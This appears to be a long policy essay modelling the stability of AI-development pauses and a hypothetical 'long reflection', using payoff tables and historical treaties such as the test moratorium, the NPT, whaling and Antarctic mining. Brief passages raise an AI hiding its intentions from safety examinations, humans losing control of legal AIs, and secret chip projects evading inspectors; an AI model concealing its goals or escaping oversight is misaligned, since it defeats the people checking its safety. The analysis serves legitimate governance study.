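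Gan also counts a breach as a success only if the follower overtakes the leader, and acknowledges that the model does not account for every way a pause might expire. A follower that secretly cut its lag from six months to three would fail by this standard but still start the race in a better position. The head-start motive could therefore remain in the last few weeks. Its strength would depend on how much three months are worth once both countries are racing, which the model does not estimate.

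### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Gan chose the payoffs as illustrations and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Changing the payoffs moves the dates a lot. For example, if the leader would win 60% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the pause and cooperation fails after month 2.9.

Cooperation can break down if racing is either too dangerous or not dangerous enough. Gan also tries a version in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe and a completed pause has a 2.3% chance. The leader would then rather tolerate a breach than start a race, so its threat to respond isn't believable until safety research has made racing less dangerous. Cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When the chance of catastrophe from racing is 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but the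 pause is worth so little that the countries stop paying for inspection almost immediately.

The leader might cheat too. Gan assumes the follower would always have twelve months to respond, but growing compute would also help a cheating leader. If twelve months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the follower's time to respond also shrinks, and cooperation fails after month 12.4.

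Rivals with equal compute have even less time. A follower six months behind the leader can catch up in 4.4 months. At the original inspection price, the two couldn't agree to pause at all, though at half that price they could at least begin a pause. Plan A aims to spread AI widely and let others catch up, so the more it succeeds, the closer the two countries come to the case where Gan finds that agreement is hardest.

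The model has only two countries, considers one round of decisions at a time, and counts only the money spent on inspection, not the risk that inspectors may learn military secrets. It leaves out renegotiation, which could make a pause easier or harder to keep. The example also freezes AI once it can automate machine-learning engineering, while Plan A stops later, at expert-level AI. If Plan A's permits held compute to one doubling a year, the response window would shrink more slowly than in the example.

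Gan's estimate of twelve months and the Plan A team's estimate of more than a decade are for different breaches. In Gan's scenario, a country that is behind secretly resumes its whole national programme and only has to pass a rival six months ahead. In the Plan A team's scenario, a government uses a small stock of hidden chips to reach a decisive advantage while inspectors watch all the other chips. If a government could misuse its declared data centres without the inspectors noticing, Gan's estimate would be more relevant.

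### Objections to the plan's stability

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that the pause would make its own collapse more dangerous, because compute built up during the 2030s would allow a much faster race. He accepts that this hardly matters to someone who thinks the default path is 99% likely to end in extinction. It matters much more to someone who puts that risk at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to keep progress slow. Davidson adds that a country leaving the deal could gain a large advantage almost at once by using software techniques the agreement had banned, and that more companies and countries would be able to race as the decade went on.

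The Plan A team agrees about the danger. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo said that the parties might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times the compute they had when they signed. The team wants to ensure that nobody can keep the new data centres if the deal fails. The United States would build its own in Mongolia, where China could easily reach them, and China would build in Canada. Each country would destroy its own machines rather than let the other capture them. According to Davidson, American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running.

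*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that both countries would then fall back on agreed reserves of chips, roughly in proportion to their strength before the deal. A country that had lost ground during the pause could regain some of its old position by ending it, much as Alta could by bombing Bora's shipyards. This temptation would be weaker because the country would lose all its new data centres and couldn't erase what its rival had learned. If the growth caps worked, it would also have little lost ground to recover.

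*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no real decision procedures. The plan details how governments would see all compute and threaten to destroy it, but according to the paper, this is only half of a deal. For the restart, the missing half would include who decides that the AIs are safe enough and what happens if Washington approves the restart and Beijing rejects it. Finke, by contrast, recommends writing an exit clause into the agreement.

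Under the deal, Kokotajlo expects hundreds of American and Chinese officials to stay in constant contact, as American and Soviet planners did during the Second World War, rather than sign a treaty and go home. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* similarly describes each country regulating its own companies and negotiating until the rules match. This might work well for routine questions, but the restart may be harder to negotiate because it could leave one country permanently ahead. The wartime allies had a common enemy, and their cooperation didn't last long after they won.

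Mowshowitz also reports doubts about whether the two countries could agree on their relative positions. One commentator thinks China would accept equality in AI but not a treaty that fixed American superiority, and another adds that the United States would insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz agrees that a bargain would be difficult, but points out that many peace agreements looked impossible until the parties signed them. The scenario adjusts the two countries' shares of other things, such as robots, which gives negotiators more to trade.

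In the discussion under Mowshowitz's article, Mitchell Porter argues that the halt itself couldn't last, because millions of AIs as capable as top human experts would produce superintelligence within a few years regardless of regulation. A member of the Plan A team replies that inspectors would watch all research on legal chips, and that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. The team puts the chance that such a project reaches expert level undetected before 2040 at around 10%. Porter answers that his argument doesn't depend on secret projects, because people would lose control of the legal AIs. If he is right, the pause could fail even if both governments kept every promise.

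Another critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, fears that researchers will find an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence can run on modest hardware. Controls on large data centres would then be useless, and Plan A would make matters worse by requiring companies to publish their research. The critic would restrict the spread of such ideas and preferably stop all AI research, which goes further than the shutdown the team calls Plan S. A team member replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant asks how secrecy would preserve the agreement if both governments knew the algorithm, since each could then secretly run a superintelligence. The critic concedes that this would still be very bad, and hopes mainly to delay the discovery.

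## Leaving the end date open

Plan A sets no binding date for the restart, but Washington and Beijing could still roughly predict it. A designer might try to make the ending unpredictable. Backward induction requires a known last round, so if Alta and Bora can't tell which year will be the last, neither can plan to defect just before it. Each would also lose future years of cooperation by breaking the pause, and if the end stays unpredictable, that loss is as large in year forty as in year one. In laboratory games, players cooperated more under random endings than under fixed ones, at least after some practice.

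Some current proposals leave the end date open. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous AI progress until it can continue without risks such as human extinction. The agreement would end when the world meets conditions that, according to Finke, include strong controls on misuse and a consensus that alignment methods work.

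### A constant chance of ending

Suppose Alta and Bora drop their thirty-year term, and the pause has the same chance of ending every year, whatever has happened before. If that chance is 8%, they can expect the pause to last another 12.5 years, even if it has already lasted twenty. The rule for a steady decline still applies, but it now uses the expected number of years remaining.

After counting the benefits of reflection, Alta loses 0.8 points for each year the pause lasts. It would lose 10 points by breaking the pause, so it gains by breaking if the expected time left is more than 12.5 years. Equivalently, if Alta waits one more year, it loses 0.8 points but has some chance of avoiding the 10-point loss because the pause ends by itself. At 8% a year, that chance is worth exactly 0.8 points.

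The expected time left never changes, so Alta's decision about whether to break stays the same as long as it still has enough stars to lose. The table shows how much Alta gains by breaking on the first day rather than never breaking, given that it can't lose more than its 50 points.

| Chance of ending each year | Expected length in years | Alta's gain from breaking at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | −6.0 |
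| 8% | 12.5 | −0.2 |
| 5% | 20 | 4.5 |
| 3.3% | 30 | 8.5 |
| 2% | 50 | 11.8 |
| 1% | 100 | 9.5 |
| 0.5% | 200 | −5.7 |

The temptation is greatest when Alta expects the pause to last about sixty years. A much longer pause would probably continue long after Alta had lost everything, and the benefits of reflection would eventually make up for the loss.

An open-ended pause with an expected length of thirty years is less tempting to break at the start than a fixed thirty-year pause, which offered Alta a gain of 14 points for breaking it then. But Alta stays tempted for about 27 years, compared with 17.5 under the fixed term, because the restart never gets any closer.

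Leaving the end date open does more to reduce the head-start motive. Two parties that keep level with each other are tempted to move first only if they expect the pause to last less than ten more years. With a fixed end date, they eventually reach that point, but with a constant 3% chance of the pause ending each year, they never do. Alta would still gain from moving first, however long it expected the pause to last, because it would both get a head start and end its decline.

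### Endings that nobody schedules

The chance of a real pause ending would change with events that the parties can follow, rather than being set by a random draw. They might predict, for example, when inspectors will no longer be able to keep up with the technology. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a rough calculation of this kind in 2023. He thought it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with an amount of computing that cost about $1 million at the time. The price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if an international ban raised hardware costs by 1,000%, about a decade of progress could cancel the increase. Better algorithms might cancel it sooner. By one estimate, the computing needed for a given result in computer vision halved every nine months, which would offset the same increase in about two and a half years.

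Alta and Bora could make a similar forecast. Suppose their pause is open-ended and expected to last another thirty years, and they then learn that in eight years a launch site will fit inside an ordinary warehouse. Alta now stands to lose only 6.4 points by waiting, so its preventive motive disappears. But the head-start motive appears because fewer than ten years remain, and the parties can't count on an orderly restart when those years are over.

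Politics can also make an end foreseeable. Some supporters of Plan A have played war games in which governments shut down AI progress for decades, and they report that the agreement often broke down. They haven't said how often or why, and players in a war game risk much less by defecting than governments would. Still, governments that expected a real agreement to break down would prepare for that.

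In the discussion of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo described how this could happen under Plan S, a long shutdown of AI progress. He was answering a commenter who wanted the great powers to destroy many of their AI chips and the factories that make them. In his scenario, by 2040 people have learned to live without the destroyed chips. Talks drag on about how to restart AI safely, openly and without concentrating power, and they seem unlikely ever to succeed. Meanwhile, a secret project with perhaps 100,000 chips has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times better since 2030. It is a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence could follow within a few more. Kokotajlo wasn't sure how likely this scenario was.

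Stalled talks help a secret programme by giving it as much time as it needs. In Gan's model, by contrast, a restart that comes on time can defeat a secret programme that begins too late. The government behind the programme would also have a reason to keep the talks from succeeding, and its rival might not be able to tell obstruction from honest disagreement.

The commenter was less worried, arguing that governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip factories probably wouldn't want a secret project, that spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding one, and that the other side would then bomb it. The hidden chips might also wear out after about five years. Another participant objected that frightened governments would still have an incentive to cheat, because they would agree on a lower limit and each could gain an advantage by exceeding it. The commenter replied that countries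 sometimes keep their word even when they could gain by breaking it.

If the pause did collapse, the commenter expected governments to need ten to twenty years to rebuild the industry, which would give them time to renew the agreement. This argument doesn't depend on good intentions, because a party that needs fifteen years to resume a forbidden activity gains little from a head start of a few months. A hidden stock of chips could still undo this protection, because its owner wouldn't have to wait for factories to be rebuilt.

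### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began a pause on nuclear testing with a fixed term, and it became open-ended. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe how public fear of fallout pushed the three governments towards a ban. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did the same, with talks on a permanent ban to begin on 31 October. All three countries carried out last-minute tests in September and October. The talks outlasted the year, and the moratorium continued.

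The negotiators mainly disagreed about inspection. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed to ban all but small underground tests, and to place a moratorium on those. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the chance of a deal at that month's summit disappeared.

Military leaders on both sides wanted to resume testing, and the Soviet Union did so on 1 September 1961. In the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), written a few days later, American analysts thought Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. By July or August the United States no longer looked likely to do so, and the Soviets probably decided in late July to go ahead. They had been preparing test sites for many months.

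Moscow announced the decision on the evening of 30 August, Washington time. The American government knew slightly earlier through intelligence, and the White House responded within about two hours, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. American tests took longer to organise. An American weapons scientist estimated that a series on the Soviet scale took about a year to prepare, and from June 1960 until early 1961 the United States had budgeted nothing for test readiness at its Nevada site. It resumed underground tests in mid-September but didn't test in the atmosphere until the following spring. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

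Neither government needed a scheduled last day to plan for the end, because each could see the pressure for testing on the other side. The Soviet Union used the open-ended period to prepare and hoped that the Americans would resume testing first, much as Germany in 1914 hoped that Russia would mobilise first. A ban that covers explosions but not preparations can give a large head start to whichever party has prepared more. In a long reflection, inspectors would therefore need to look for fuelled ships and trained crews as well as launches.

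The exact timing may have had another cause. A conference of non-aligned countries was due to open in Belgrade two days after the announcement, and Moscow probably expected it to condemn any new tests. The UN General Assembly would also soon discuss a test ban. The U.S. State Department document suggests that the Soviets expected to lose less by acting before these meetings than after them. If so, the prospect of a higher penalty created its own deadline. Alta would face the same choice if it knew the penalty for breaking the pause would rise from 10 points to 15 next month.

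The evidence for these motives is a guess by American analysts about Soviet thinking. The analysts also gave great weight to the Berlin crisis, in which Moscow wanted to look strong, and they thought the most urgent technical reason for testing was work on missile defences. Either concern could also have ended a moratorium with a fixed term. The pause had no inspectors or agreed penalties, so its failure after almost three years is weaker evidence about open-ended pauses that have both.

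### Withdrawal clauses

Many treaties with no end date let a member leave after giving notice. For example, Finke lists notice periods of three months for the Biological Weapons Convention and twelve months for the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. Once a major party to a pause gives notice, the others know when its restraint will stop, which starts the countdown that the designers tried to avoid.

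A withdrawal clause also reduces what a party loses by leaving. If Alta could leave lawfully and lose 4 points instead of 10, it would gain by leaving whenever it expected the pause to last more than five years, instead of 12.5. But a government with no lawful way out might refuse to sign or might cheat in secret, and notice of withdrawal at least gives the others some time to respond or make a better offer.

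For an agreement to limit AI, Finke recommends a notice period of four months, because the fastest construction of a large data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would be free to resume before it caught up. About 72% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements are longer. Alta and Bora would also have to consider each other. If Alta prepared in advance and Bora needed a year to get ready, four months' notice would leave Alta with an eight-month lead.

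In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles and had no end date. The United States left in 2002 under a clause that allowed withdrawal after "extraordinary events". President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and rogue states, and pointed to how much had changed since the Soviet collapse. The United States was not losing ground to Russia, so fear of falling behind it doesn't explain the withdrawal. A threat from outsiders had made the treaty less valuable to the United States.

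Even without the clause, members could still withdraw in some cases. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members generally can't withdraw from a treaty that doesn't provide for it, but the convention makes an exception for some fundamental changes that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the members could be such a change. If no outsider could overtake them, Finke would leave the clause out.

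### The Non-Proliferation Treaty without an end date

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 began with a fixed term and later became indefinite. Five countries with nuclear weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and the other members promised not to acquire them. The five wanted a permanent treaty from the start. According to *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), a report by the disarmament research group Acronym, Italy, Germany and Sweden were among the countries that did not. They wanted to be able to build nuclear weapons if the treaty failed and many other countries built them. The negotiators compromised on twenty-five years from 1970, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

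As the treaty's 1995 end date approached, many countries without nuclear weapons saw the decision on extending it as one of their few means of putting pressure on the five nuclear powers. But they were afraid to use it, because the treaty protected them from their neighbours. In the two weeks before the conference, Britain announced that it would retire its free-fall nuclear bombs by the end of 1998. Britain and France dropped an exemption they had sought in talks on a test ban, and the UN Security Council adopted updated security assurances.

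Vice-President Al Gore told the conference that the treaty should not become "a covenant subject to revocation at regular intervals", as Usborne reported in the *Independent*. Malaysia and thirteen other countries preferred a series of 25-year periods. In the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Malaysia's delegate said that these periods would have made the treaty indefinite in effect and kept a legal basis for judging whether the nuclear powers had honoured their promises. He called the permanent version a "carte blanche" for them. South Africa had earlier considered a similar plan. The Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* describes a memo that recommended rolling periods with a positive vote and opposed any extension that would eventually let the treaty lapse.

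Canada's proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely had 111 sponsors among the 179 members. The nuclear powers and their allies had lobbied hard for this majority, and some governments had traded their support for aid or commercial favours. On 11 May 1995 the conference made the treaty permanent without a vote. Malaysia objected that there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have produced a different result.

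*The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) explains that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it as part of a package that included stronger reviews every five years and a list of disarmament goals, such as finishing a comprehensive test ban treaty by September 1996. A Canadian ambassador described the aim as "permanence with accountability". Clinton (1995), in *Statement on Extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, called the extension unconditional, but Acronym reports that many others thought it depended on the rest of the package.

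The treaty has lasted well. It has about 190 members, and only North Korea has used the withdrawal clause. North Korea gave notice in 1993, changed its mind before the notice expired, and withdrew in 2003, though many members don't recognise the withdrawal. The promises made in return for permanence have been kept less well. Diplomats finished the test ban treaty, but Burr and Montford noted in 2003 that the United States and other major powers had not ratified it. Kimball and Rydell found strong support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2020, but warned that it might not last if members did not meet the goals set in 1995.

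Removing the end date from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took away an occasion when the nuclear powers had to offer something for renewal. Bora might likewise offer generous concessions for an open-ended pause and then stop making them once it had one. Alta would be safer if it received something it could keep before giving up its right to refuse an extension.

The treaty's long life is only modest evidence that an open-ended reflection would last. Most of its members benefit every year from their neighbours' restraint and aren't waiting for a day when everyone may build nuclear weapons, whereas Alta and Bora would be waiting for the day when they may settle the stars.

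### A pause that lasts too long

Barnett's main concern was that an AI pause with no expiry date might never end. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI by law for more than ten extra years, with no predictable end. He argued that even a temporary pause could become permanent, as happened after Germany suspended some of its nuclear power in 2011. The planned three-month suspension became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power altogether.

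Barnett saw two reasons why AI might go the same way. If companies have to prove that an AI is safe, they may fail for decades, because an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. Computing power and knowledge would also accumulate during the pause, so the longer people waited to lift it, the larger and more frightening the resulting jump would be. He doubted that separate countries could maintain a pause for more than a few decades without a worldwide police state. The habits formed under that state might outlast the pause, and people might come to see a world without new technology as natural.

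Barnett also looked at past moratoriums, which he divided into those that governments soon lifted, such as the one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, and those that became lasting bans. He counted the 1958 halt to nuclear testing as a lasting ban because the treaty of 1963 prohibited tests above ground. But the halt collapsed before the treaty was signed, and the treaty still allowed underground tests, so this example suggests at least as strongly that open-ended pauses are fragile as that they are permanent.

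One critic replied that people and governments would give up the pause before they accepted a police state. Another said experts could approve particular kinds of AI as they found them safe, while dangerous kinds stayed restricted indefinitely, so a pause needn't forbid everything until a single release date. Barnett had no objection to good permanent rules, but thought most people understand a moratorium as a ban on building the technology at all. Ord's plan to adopt radical technologies case by case is closer to the second critic's version.

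Whether a pause of thousands of years would be too long depends partly on ethics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that a delay of over ten million years could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. Barnett objected that this treats people alive today as replaceable, although they would lose the wealth and medical advances that AI might bring. He also questioned the assumption that a civilisation that waited a million years would build a future as valuable as one built now.

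A party that agreed with Barnett would also be harder to keep in the pause. In the table, Alta has no reason to break a pause with an expected length of 200 years, but only because it gains 0.2 points from reflection every year. If Alta's leaders decided that further reflection was worth nothing, they could gain 34 points by breaking the same pause at the start.

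## Ending the pause only by agreement

A consensus exit rule lets Alta refuse a restart that would ruin it, which it can't do in an open-ended pause. Bora is then more likely to be the frustrated party, because it could claim most of the stars but needs permission to start from Alta, its weaker rival.

### What a veto is worth

Suppose that by year 30 Bora wants to launch. On strength alone it would get 80 of the 100 points and Alta 20, but Alta can now refuse to end the pause. Bora could still break the pause, which would leave it with 70 points after the usual loss of 10. It will therefore give up at most 10 points for Alta's consent, so Alta can get at most 30 points, instead of the 20 it would have had on a fixed date.

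With thirty years of reflection added, Alta gets 36 points by waiting. Breaking the pause after t years gives it 40 − 0.8t, as before, and this exceeds 36 only in the first five years. Alta now gains by breaking only while more than 25 years remain, instead of 12.5. The general rule becomes

(yearly loss − yearly benefit) × years remaining > 2 × cost of breaking

With a veto, the loss from breaking the pause both deters Alta from breaking it and determines how much Bora will concede for Alta's consent to end it, so a loss of 12 points is enough to keep Alta from breaking at the start. Without a veto, the loss would have to reach 24 points.

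Alta may not get the full amount. If Bora broke the pause in year 30, Alta would have 20 points, so it would be better off accepting 21 than provoking a breach. The two might split the difference.

| Exit rule | Alta's points at the restart | Alta's gain from breaking on the first day | Alta gains by breaking while more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, no veto | 20 | 14 | 12.5 years remain |
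| Veto, Bora pays 5 points | 25 | 9 | 18.75 years remain |
| Veto, Bora pays 10 points | 30 | 4 | 25 years remain |

Alta's bargaining position also weakens each year it refuses, because Bora's share grows by a point and the most Alta can ask for falls by a point. By year 40, that would be 20 points. A patient Bora could wait, so the veto is worth most against a party in a hurry.

The rule moves part of the danger to the end of the pause. Bora's total from breaking the pause is 40 + 1.2t, which rises every year. If Alta asks for 35 points in year 30, Bora gets 71 by handing them over and 76 by breaking the pause, so it breaks it. Alta could ask for too much if it overestimated how much Bora would lose from a breach. Bora would have a reason to claim that the loss would be small, so Alta might not believe it even when it told the truth.

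### A price that Bora could take back

Alta loses its veto once it agrees to end the pause. Bora is still the stronger party the next day, and if it can then seize the extra 10 points, the commitment problem remains after the restart. If Alta thinks there is an even chance that Bora will keep its word, the promise is worth 5 points, which puts Alta in the middle row of the table. If Alta is sure that Bora will cheat, it expects to get nothing in return for its consent and may refuse any restart.

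The terms have to hold after the restart, so Bora would do better to offer Alta something that Bora can't easily take back, such as the chance to launch first. If space industry doubles every year and both sides grow at the same rate, a head start of about nine months would raise Alta's share from 20 points to 30. Bora could break this promise too, by launching early, but when Alta found out, its own ships would already be on their way. This compensation would still fail if Bora could later take the settled systems by force.

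### Whose agreement counts

With more than two parties, designers can require unanimity or a large majority, or they can tie the restart to the judgement of experts.

Unanimity protects every declining party, but it also lets parties that would lose nothing demand concessions. Suppose nine smaller powers join the pause, each with a veto. Bora will still give up no more than 10 points in total, yet any of the ten other parties can block the deal. If each asks for only 2 points, the total is 20, and Bora does better by breaking the pause. Each party also has a reason to sign last, when its refusal would waste everything Bora has already promised.

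A supermajority rule reduces this holding out because Bora no longer needs the votes of the greediest parties, but it may not need Alta's vote either. If nine of the eleven votes are enough, Bora can win over eight of the small powers, and Alta is back to 20 points unless it finds two allies to help block the restart. Each side would also gain by adding friendly voters. It could recruit new members or, in a pause lasting centuries, encourage a friendly region to become independent and claim a vote.

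When experts judge whether the pause can end, nobody has a vote to sell. But if their judgement is the only condition, Alta has no veto and can see the evidence building towards a restart that leaves it with 20 points. Bora might then fund research to show that the question is settled, and Alta research to raise new doubts. Whoever appoints the experts might decide the result. This would be a serious weakness in a long reflection, because no experiment could show that a panel was biased about what is worth doing with the universe.

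### Proposed tests for superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done ..." and strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed it.

The statement doesn't specify how to measure either condition. In a poll by the institute, 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*). A later poll could perhaps show that the public supported a restart, but the statement doesn't specify which countries' publics would count. One signatory argues in *The perpetual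 technological cage* that the consensus should be global, because the United States or China could otherwise build superintelligence and stop everyone else from following. Giving every country a say would protect those that are far behind, but it would also create many more possible holdouts.

Even the signatories disagree about what they signed. Hardin quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says it only demands adequate safety measures and is not a ban, or even a moratorium in the usual sense. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, says it unequivocally calls for a global ban. The harder the conditions would be to meet, the less these readings differ in practice.

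Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected less to the prohibition than to the test for lifting it. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes him as saying that he would have kept quiet if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He didn't see how research could continue if developers had to prove safety first. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz, who signed, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". His answer is a reasonable defence of a public appeal, but governments can't restart under a treaty until they know what its conditions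 mean.

Scher and colleagues are more specific about the conditions for ending their proposed halt. They suggest

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence;
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI;
- a cautious AI project that the whole world can monitor.

Leaders might add other conditions, such as dealing with mass unemployment or the concentration of power. But the draft's articles on duration and revision don't mention any of these, so meeting them wouldn't end the halt automatically. An Executive Council would have to amend the agreement by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China.

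The United States and China would therefore each have a veto, while other countries could only recommend changes. With only two vetoes, fewer countries could hold out for concessions, but the rule doesn't protect a declining country outside the council. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the others could attack. These terms would make leaving very damaging for most countries, though it is doubtful that anyone could impose them on the United States or China. If someone could, the terms would also let either country demand more in return for agreeing to a restart.

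In the 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues accept that the halt may not last long enough. Leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, can be amended only if every party accepts the change. But a majority of a fifteen-member council could change the technical limits, including how much computing developers may use to train an AI. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. The ban on superintelligence would remain, but those six could allow the world to come much closer to building it. A party that relied on its veto over the restart would need a veto over these limits too.

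### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission decided to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, and the moratorium took effect in 1986. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, the decision required members to keep the moratorium under review, based on the best scientific advice. Members were to assess its effect on whale stocks and consider other limits by 1990, but the limits are still zero.

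The voting rule explains much of this. Under the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), each government has one vote, and changing catch limits requires three-quarters of the votes cast. If all 89 members voted, resuming whaling would take 67 votes, so 23 members could block it. The 1990 deadline was for considering a change, so without enough votes for one, the existing limits stayed in force.

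The latest attempt failed at the commission's meeting in Hobart, which ended on 2 October 2026. Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a path back to commercial whaling, but Grenada withdrew the resolution on the last day. The same meeting rejected a South Atlantic whale sanctuary, as several earlier meetings had. A new sanctuary also needs three-quarters of the votes, so the rule has blocked tighter restrictions as well as looser ones.

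Any government can join the convention by notifying the United States in writing, even if its country has never hunted whales. The Consulate-General of Japan in Sydney complains in *Whaling Japanese Government Position* that countries without whaling industries joined rapidly in the 1980s to campaign against whaling. Critics have long accused Japan of using foreign aid to win the votes of small states.

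Japan also accused its opponents of changing the test for ending the pause. In 2001 its commissioner, Minoru Morimoto, said in *Opening Statement Of Japans Minoru Morimoto To IWC* that the commission could adopt a cautious method for setting catches, which its own Scientific Committee had recommended, or keep delaying for "emotional and political reasons". Two years later, in *Statement By Japan’s Whaling Commission Mr. Minoru Morimoto*, he complained that after ten years the members still hadn't finished the wider management scheme that was meant to precede a restart. This is Japan's account. Many governments opposed commercial whaling on principle, and no finding about whale numbers would have changed their votes.

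Frustrated members had ways to keep hunting without breaking the rules. A government that objects to a new rule in time isn't bound by it, and Norway hunts under such an objection. The International Whaling Commission's *Schedule* (2018), which sets out the detailed rules, notes that Japan used the same right to exempt itself partly from a sanctuary in the Southern Ocean. Governments may also license whaling for research. Japan did so for decades, although the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the permits for its Antarctic programme were not for purposes of scientific research.

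Japan finally announced on 26 December 2018 that it would leave the International Whaling Commission, days before that year's deadline for giving notice. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan cited the neglected review of 1990 among its reasons. According to the Fisheries Agency of Japan, the withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019 and Japan resumed commercial whaling the next month. But it hunted only in its own waters and stopped whaling in the Antarctic, as VnExpress' *Japan to withdraw from International Whaling Commission* reported. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Japan Ties Its Own Hands in Withdrawing from the IWC* (2019) argued that Japan would have had more freedom if it had stayed in the convention.

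The moratorium survived, although Kämmerer (2026), in *Die Internationale Walfangkommission (IWC)*, counts three countries that still hunt whales despite it. Restraint still makes sense for other countries when Japan hunts in its own waters, but Alta would gain nothing by staying in the pause if Bora left and began claiming stars. Japan's patience for almost thirty years after 1990 is also weak evidence that Bora would be patient, because Japan could still catch some whales, while Bora could claim no stars during the pause.

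### The Antarctic mining ban

Antarctica has a more elaborate exit rule. In 1988 the countries that jointly govern the continent agreed on a convention to regulate mining there, but it collapsed when Australia and France refused to join. In 1991 they signed a protocol that bans mining, and it took effect in January 1998. The ban has no expiry date, although people often say it expires in 2048. Only the procedure for changing it will be different then.

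Until January 2048, an amendment needs the agreement of every *consultative party*, a state with a vote in Antarctic affairs. From then on, any of these states can call a review conference. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all the protocol's members, if that majority includes three-quarters (at least 20) of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. The amendment then takes effect only if three-quarters of the current consultative parties ratify it, including all 26 of the 1991 parties, so each of those 26 keeps a veto. An amendment that lifts the ban must also contain binding rules for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.

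If the conference adopts such an amendment but it hasn't taken effect within three years, any member may give notice and leave the protocol two years later. Nobody could leave by this route before 2053. The clause was a compromise with the United States, which had objected to a ban that a single country could keep in place forever.

A frustrated member can't use the clause alone. It first has to persuade most of the others, and everyone then has at least five years to prepare or negotiate. The clause also limits what a holdout can demand, but that makes a veto less useful to a party in Alta's position. Suppose Bora has enough allies to use a similar clause and would lose only 4 points by leaving lawfully. Alta could then ask for at most 24 points in return for its consent, and it would gain by breaking the pause whenever more than 17.5 years remained, rather than only when more than 25 did.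 If there were only two parties, Bora could never use the clause, because it couldn't form a majority without Alta.

A requirement like the one for binding mining rules would help in a long reflection. If launches couldn't resume until the parties had agreed how to divide the stars, a vote to restart wouldn't set off a scramble, although Bora might still ignore the division later. Nobody has tested any of these provisions yet, and the ban has been easy to keep because mining under the Antarctic ice would be difficult. If mining became easier by the 2040s, governments could come to treat the 2048 review date as the ban's end, although it has no set end, and they would have a reason to secure good positions before then.

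### A pause that nobody can end

The economist Robin Hanson objects that a long reflection might never end if ending it requires a consensus. In his view, many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much tighter control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he thinks such control could fairly be called world government. He shares Barnett's worry about habit, and expects many people to come to see a static world devoted to discussing values as ideal. Any small group with a veto could then keep the pause in place, possibly forever.

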